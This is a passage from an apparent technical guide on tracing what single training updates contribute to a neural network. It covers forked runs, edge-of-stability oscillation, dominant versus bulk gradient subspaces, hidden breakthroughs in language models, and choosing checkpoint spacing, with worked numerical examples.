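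Comparing two adjacent checkpoints will rarely show that a single update created a mechanism, since features often form gradually and a new circuit may depend on parts that developed long before. If one update seems to complete a mechanism, the researcher can add that update's weight change to the weights from ten or 100 updates earlier. If the ability doesn't appear, the update depended on changes made in between, and it would be wrong to attribute the mechanism to that update's batch alone.

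## Relating one update to the finished model

An update that seems to complete a mechanism may make no difference to the finished model, because thousands of other updates come after it. To find out whether it does, the researcher has to continue training from the states with and without the update and compare the two final models.

### Why an effect fades, lasts or grows

Suppose two copies of a model differ by a small amount $\delta_t$ in their weights, and both train on the same batches with plain gradient descent. To a first approximation, each step changes the difference to

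$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t$$

where $H_t$ is the curvature of the batch loss. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, a step multiplies the difference by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With a learning rate of 0.1, small differences in this factor add up quickly:

| Curvature | Factor per step | Size of the difference after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.00003 times the original |
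| 0.001 | 0.9999 | 0.99 times |
| −0.1 | 1.01 | 2.7 times |
| 21 | −1.1 | 13,800 times |

Training pulls the copies back together in moderately steep directions and leaves the difference about the same in nearly flat ones. The copies move apart where the loss curves downwards, and also in extremely steep directions, because each step overshoots the low point by more than the last. Later data also matter, since the model tends to forget a fact unless training repeats it.

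A difference can last in the weights without mattering much. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) sorts the directions in one network's weight space by how training affects a small change to the initial weights. Training amplifies the change in some directions, shrinks it in others, and leaves it about the same size in the rest. Training worked well when confined to about 300 of the shrinking directions or about 1,000 of the amplifying ones, but it needed around 4,000 of the directions that leave a change about the same size. Some changes may therefore survive only because they lie in directions that training hardly uses.

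### Forked runs

A forked run measures the lasting effect directly:

1. Save the full state before the update, then compute the real update and the control update from it.
2. Keep the optimizer state that each update produced, so that the control branch doesn't inherit the batch's delayed push from the real run.
3. Train both branches on the same later batches, with the same learning rates and random states.
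4. Run a third branch that exactly duplicates one of the others. The two should end with identical weights, and if they don't, numerical noise is contributing to the results.
5. Measure the probes often at first, then at growing intervals until the end of training.
6. Repeat the whole fork with new seeds for the later data order and other random choices, using the same seed for both branches of each pair.

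If the batch's text appears again later, both branches will learn from it, and the comparison measures only what the extra exposure added.

Holding later data fixed removes one source of difference, but it also ties the result to that data. Repeating the fork with different seeds shows whether the result holds more generally. In an invented example, eight seeds give final differences of +0.031, −0.018, +0.012, −0.027, +0.022, +0.005, −0.014 and +0.009 nats, where a positive number means the update lowered the loss. Someone who ran only the first pair would report a lasting gain of 0.031 nats. The average of all eight is 0.0025 nats, with a standard error of 0.007, so there is no sign of a systematic effect. Detecting a true effect of 0.005 nats at two standard errors would take about 64 pairs.

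### A single weight can redirect training

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) used forked runs to measure how sensitive training is to small changes. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies to the end with the same batches and randomness. Without the change, the two copies ended up identical. One kind of change was the gradient of an extra batch, rescaled to a chosen size. This amounts to one additional training step without momentum, so the experiment comes close to testing the effect of a single update.

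To compare the finished networks, they used the loss barrier, which is the largest rise in loss on the straight line between two sets of weights:

$$B = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\alpha\theta_T + (1-\alpha)\theta'_T\big) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_T) - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta'_T)\Big]$$

If the two networks have losses of 0.10 and 0.14, which average 0.12, and the network halfway between them has a loss of 0.92, the barrier is at least 0.92 − 0.12 = 0.80. A barrier near zero means the networks lie in the same low region of the loss surface, or basin. A high barrier means they are separate solutions, which may be equally good.

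Kwok and colleagues changed the weights of image classifiers at different points in training on CIFAR-10. At the very start, a change of 0.01% of the size of the initial weights was enough to create a large barrier. Changing a single weight out of about a million had the same result, even though that change was smaller than the noise from ordinary hardware. The same changes produced much lower barriers when made 0.5% of the way through training, after about 125 steps. Past the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the initial weights' size produced any barrier.

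Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, which would create a barrier without a real difference. Kwok and colleagues tried reordering the neurons to match, but this didn't lower the barriers. A longer learning-rate warm-up and a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, but even together they didn't remove the sensitivity at the start. The paper's main text and appendix report opposite effects for both batch size and weight decay.

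The linear formula above predicts that the distance between the copies can grow exponentially, but in these experiments neither the distance nor the barrier did. A large distance also doesn't always mean a large barrier. In one set of tests, Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier pretrained on CIFAR-100 and changed one copy at the first step. The copies ended about 39 units apart whether the change was 0.001% or 0.1% of the initial weights' size, yet the barrier was zero to two decimal places in both cases, so the copies were still in the same basin.

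Pretrained language models were less predictable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, both about whether one sentence answers or follows from another, the most pretrained model had the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also sometimes made OLMo-1B less stable when it was fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted their pretraining data and become brittle. The fine-tuning results average only two runs each. The researchers changed the language models only during fine-tuning, so the results don't show how far one update in the middle of pretraining can redirect a language model.

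### One pair of runs is weak evidence of a cause

Suppose a branch with an update learns to solve a type of puzzle and the control branch, trained without that update, doesn't. The update made the difference for that starting state and that later data. But in an unstable period, changing one arbitrary weight might have made the same difference, in which case the content of the batch had no special role.

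A single pair of branches, one with the update and one without, can easily differ by chance. Suppose 40% of runs from a certain state learn a skill, regardless of the update. Once the two branches have fully diverged, they will differ in 48% of pairs (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). In half of those, or 24% of all pairs, only the branch with the update will have learned the skill.

Chance is easier to rule out with 20 pairs. If 16 of the branches with the update and 8 of the controls learn the skill, the difference is 40 percentage points with a standard error of about 14. The researcher also needs branches that start with updates from other batches. If those branches also learn the skill 80% of the time, the effect isn't specific to this batch.

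### Steps that cancel out

Many updates move the weights back and forth across a steep valley in the loss while making slow progress along the valley floor. With a fixed learning rate $\eta$, the oscillation shrinks if the curvature across the valley is below $2/\eta$ and grows if it is above. Gradient descent often settles close to that limit, which researchers call the edge of stability. According to *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026), a large part of training takes place there.

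*Edge Flow* (2026) describes the weights at this stage as a slowly moving centre $\bar w_t$ plus an oscillation of size $x_t$ along a steep direction $u_t$:

$$\theta_t \approx \bar w_t + (-1)^t x_t u_t$$

Suppose a model alternates between the two sides of a valley, each at a distance $x = 0.01$ from the centre, while the centre moves 0.001 per step along the valley. Two adjacent checkpoints then differ by 0.02 across the valley and 0.001 along it, so the oscillation accounts for 99.75% of the squared distance between them. After 100 steps, the model is back on the side where it started, and it differs from the starting checkpoint only by the 0.1 that the centre has moved.

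The oscillation doesn't grow without limit because it changes the path of the centre. *Rod Flow* (2026) explains this by expanding the loss to third order. If $\lambda$ is the curvature along $u$, the average gradient on the two sides of the valley is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\nabla\mathcal{L}(\bar w + xu) + \nabla\mathcal{L}(\bar w - xu)\big] \approx \nabla\mathcal{L}(\bar w) + \tfrac{x^2}{2}\nabla\lambda(\bar w)$$

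The extra term pushes the centre towards places where the valley is less steep, and the push strengthens as the oscillation grows. A model called central flow follows only the averaged path and, according to *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), includes the oscillation only through its covariance. Central flow matches the averaged path very well in experiments on many datasets and architectures. All these models describe gradient descent on the full training set, but language models train on batches.

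### Where the lasting progress happens

Batch noise can produce similar movement even when the learning rate is well below the limit. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that the gradient soon lies almost entirely within the few steepest directions, and suggested that learning might happen mostly there. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested that idea on three small classifiers. They called the steepest directions, one for each class, the dominant subspace and everything else the bulk. Once the dominant part of the gradient was at least 95% as long as the whole gradient, they switched to keeping either only the dominant part of each update or only the bulk part.

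When each update kept only its part in the dominant subspace, the training loss stopped falling and even rose slightly. Removing that part and keeping the rest, called the bulk, let training go as well as before, although each update lost most of its length. The image network had about 53% training accuracy when this change was made, so the result wasn't limited to the last stage of learning. When the full training set was used at every step, the gradient left the dominant subspace almost at once, which shows that batch noise had kept it there.

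Their toy model makes the reason clear. It has a steep weight $x$ and a shallow weight $y$, with loss $(1000x^2 + y^2)/2$, and each of its two batches adds or subtracts $100xy$. At $x = 0.01$ and $y = 0.5$, with a learning rate of 0.0001, one update has these effects:

| Batch used | Loss change from the steep weight | Loss change from the shallow weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.042 | −0.000075 |
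| Second | +0.048 | +0.000025 |
| Average | +0.003 | −0.000025 |

Almost all of the difference between adjacent checkpoints is in the steep weight. But over 10,000 updates, the shallow weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.18, which reduces the loss by about 0.108.

Later experiments support this picture. In *BSFA* (2025), rescaling the bulk part of the updates strongly affected how fast training converged, while rescaling the dominant part hardly affected it. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same result when several machines train separately and periodically average their weights. The dominant part still has some use, since *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that training on the bulk alone from the start often diverged at larger learning rates. Song and colleagues also found that momentum and Adam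 enlarge the bulk part of each update, so the difference between adjacent checkpoints from a language-model run may reflect more of the lasting progress than these small examples suggest.

### When to average over many updates

An adjacent pair, with a control update, is the right comparison for finding out what one batch did. The result still includes the batch's own push across the valley, though, which the next few updates may undo. For a question about where training is heading, it is better to average the weights over $K$ checkpoints on each side of step $t$:

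$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_{t+k} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\theta_{t-k}$$

Oscillations largely cancel in the difference between two checkpoints $K$ steps apart, while steady movement accumulates over all $K$ steps. But the researcher can no longer attribute the result to any one batch.

To decide whether averaging is worthwhile, a researcher can divide the distance between two checkpoints 100 steps apart by the total length of the 100 updates between them. The ratio is 1 if the weights moved in a straight line. It is about 0.1 if the updates have equal lengths and unrelated directions, or about 0.4 if a momentum of 0.9 carries part of each update into the next. A lower value means the updates largely cancel out.

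### Breakthroughs that the average loss hides

Averaging over examples has a cost of its own, since it can hide sudden improvements. To find them, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, used POLCA, which divides the loss change among both examples and directions. For an example $x$ and a direction $b$ of length 1, the share is

$$\langle b, \nabla\mathcal{L}(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \Delta_t\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_t(x,b)\,\langle b, \Delta_t\rangle^2$$

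where $\lambda_t(x,b)$ is the curvature of that example's loss along $b$. If the gradient along $b$ is 2, the movement is −0.01 and the curvature is 50, the share is −0.02 + 0.0025 = −0.0175. In practice, Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate the curvature from that of the whole dataset, and the $\Delta_t$ in their experiments spans 20 updates.

One method collects the steepest directions at many checkpoints, then discards any along which the average loss rose over training, since those probably reflect oscillation. For each remaining direction, it adds up each example's shares of the change in loss over time and groups examples whose curves have similar shapes. Examples that improve together along one direction may depend on the same skill.

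The first test of the method used a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. The table shows the largest share of carries in any group, and the fraction of groups with a sudden change after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

| Curves used for grouping | Largest share of carries | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
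|---|---|---|
| Loss of each answer token | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss change per weight | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not carrying, while POLCA found both. The comparison somewhat favors POLCA, because POLCA forms new groups for every direction and so has many more chances to produce a nearly pure group. As printed, the formula for dating a breakthrough gives the point where a falling loss levels off, though the paper describes that point as the start of the breakthrough.

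Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and kept 26 directions. For 22 of them, at least one group had a simple grammatical description. One group contained words such as "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along another direction, the model improved on noun phrases that rename the noun before them but got worse on similar phrases in lists. The researchers chose the final labels partly by hand, and they warn that one direction may mix several concepts. Saving checkpoints often enough may be too expensive for large models.

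### Abrupt behaviour from gradual change

Conversely, behaviour can jump while the internal change is smooth. The standard example is grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new problems jumps long after it has memorized its training problems. This happened in the small transformer that learned addition.

A simplified example shows how a jump in accuracy could arise without any unusual update. Suppose that, on a new problem, memorization gives a wrong answer a logit of 5, and each update adds 0.001 to the right answer's logit, which starts at zero. The right answer overtakes the wrong one at about update 5,000, and accuracy on that problem goes from 0% to 100% in one step. That update added the same 0.001 as each one before it, and without it the switch would have come one update later. If these are the only two possible answers, the right answer's probability rises much more gradually,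 from 1% to 99% over about 9,200 updates.

Accuracy is a poor guide to which update mattered, so researchers should also track the log-probability of the right answer. Even a jump in log-probability may have gradual causes inside the network, as in the attention-head experiments Barez and colleagues describe.

### Choosing the spacing

When checkpoints are far apart, many different sequences of changes could have happened between them. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained language models on Wikipedia with a record of which people, places and other entities appear in the text at each step. They tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and counted the facts it had learned or forgotten since the previous test. Summed over the intervals, the model learned 8% of the facts that appeared one to ten times and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than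 1,000 times, so frequency alone doesn't explain learning.

Each interval covers about 650 million tokens. If a fact appears three times in an interval and the model answers correctly at the end, any of the three exposures could have been decisive, or none of them. A fact that the model learned and forgot within the interval looks the same as one it never learned. Gottesman and colleagues also released checkpoints every 1,000 steps. These narrow the text to about 33 million tokens but still leave 1,000 candidate updates.

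Single-update comparisons over a whole run would be far too expensive, so the researcher has to narrow the search:

1. Run the probes on existing checkpoints and find the interval with the largest change in log-probability.
2. Replay that interval from its first checkpoint, saving ten evenly spaced states, and check that the replay ends where the original run did.
3. If one of the ten parts contains most of the change, replay that part at finer spacing. If the change is spread evenly, stop there and study the interval as a whole.
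4. Compare single updates only where the change is concentrated in a short stretch, with control updates for each.
5. Fork the run at the most promising update and continue both branches to the end, with several seeds.

Suppose a probe's loss falls from 6.0 to 4.0 nats over 20,000 updates. If it falls evenly, each update lowers it by 0.0001 nats, which is too little to measure when numerical noise is 0.002 nats. If 1.2 nats of the drop occur within 100 updates, each of those updates lowers the loss by 0.012 nats on average, and comparing adjacent checkpoints becomes practical.

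The search works best after the unstable early period of training, because a rounding difference during that period can send the replay towards another solution, and the event may then come at a different step or not at all. Reordering the batches within the final stretch is another test. If the drop moves with a particular batch, that batch probably matters, but if it stays at about the same step, it depends more on the state the model had already reached.
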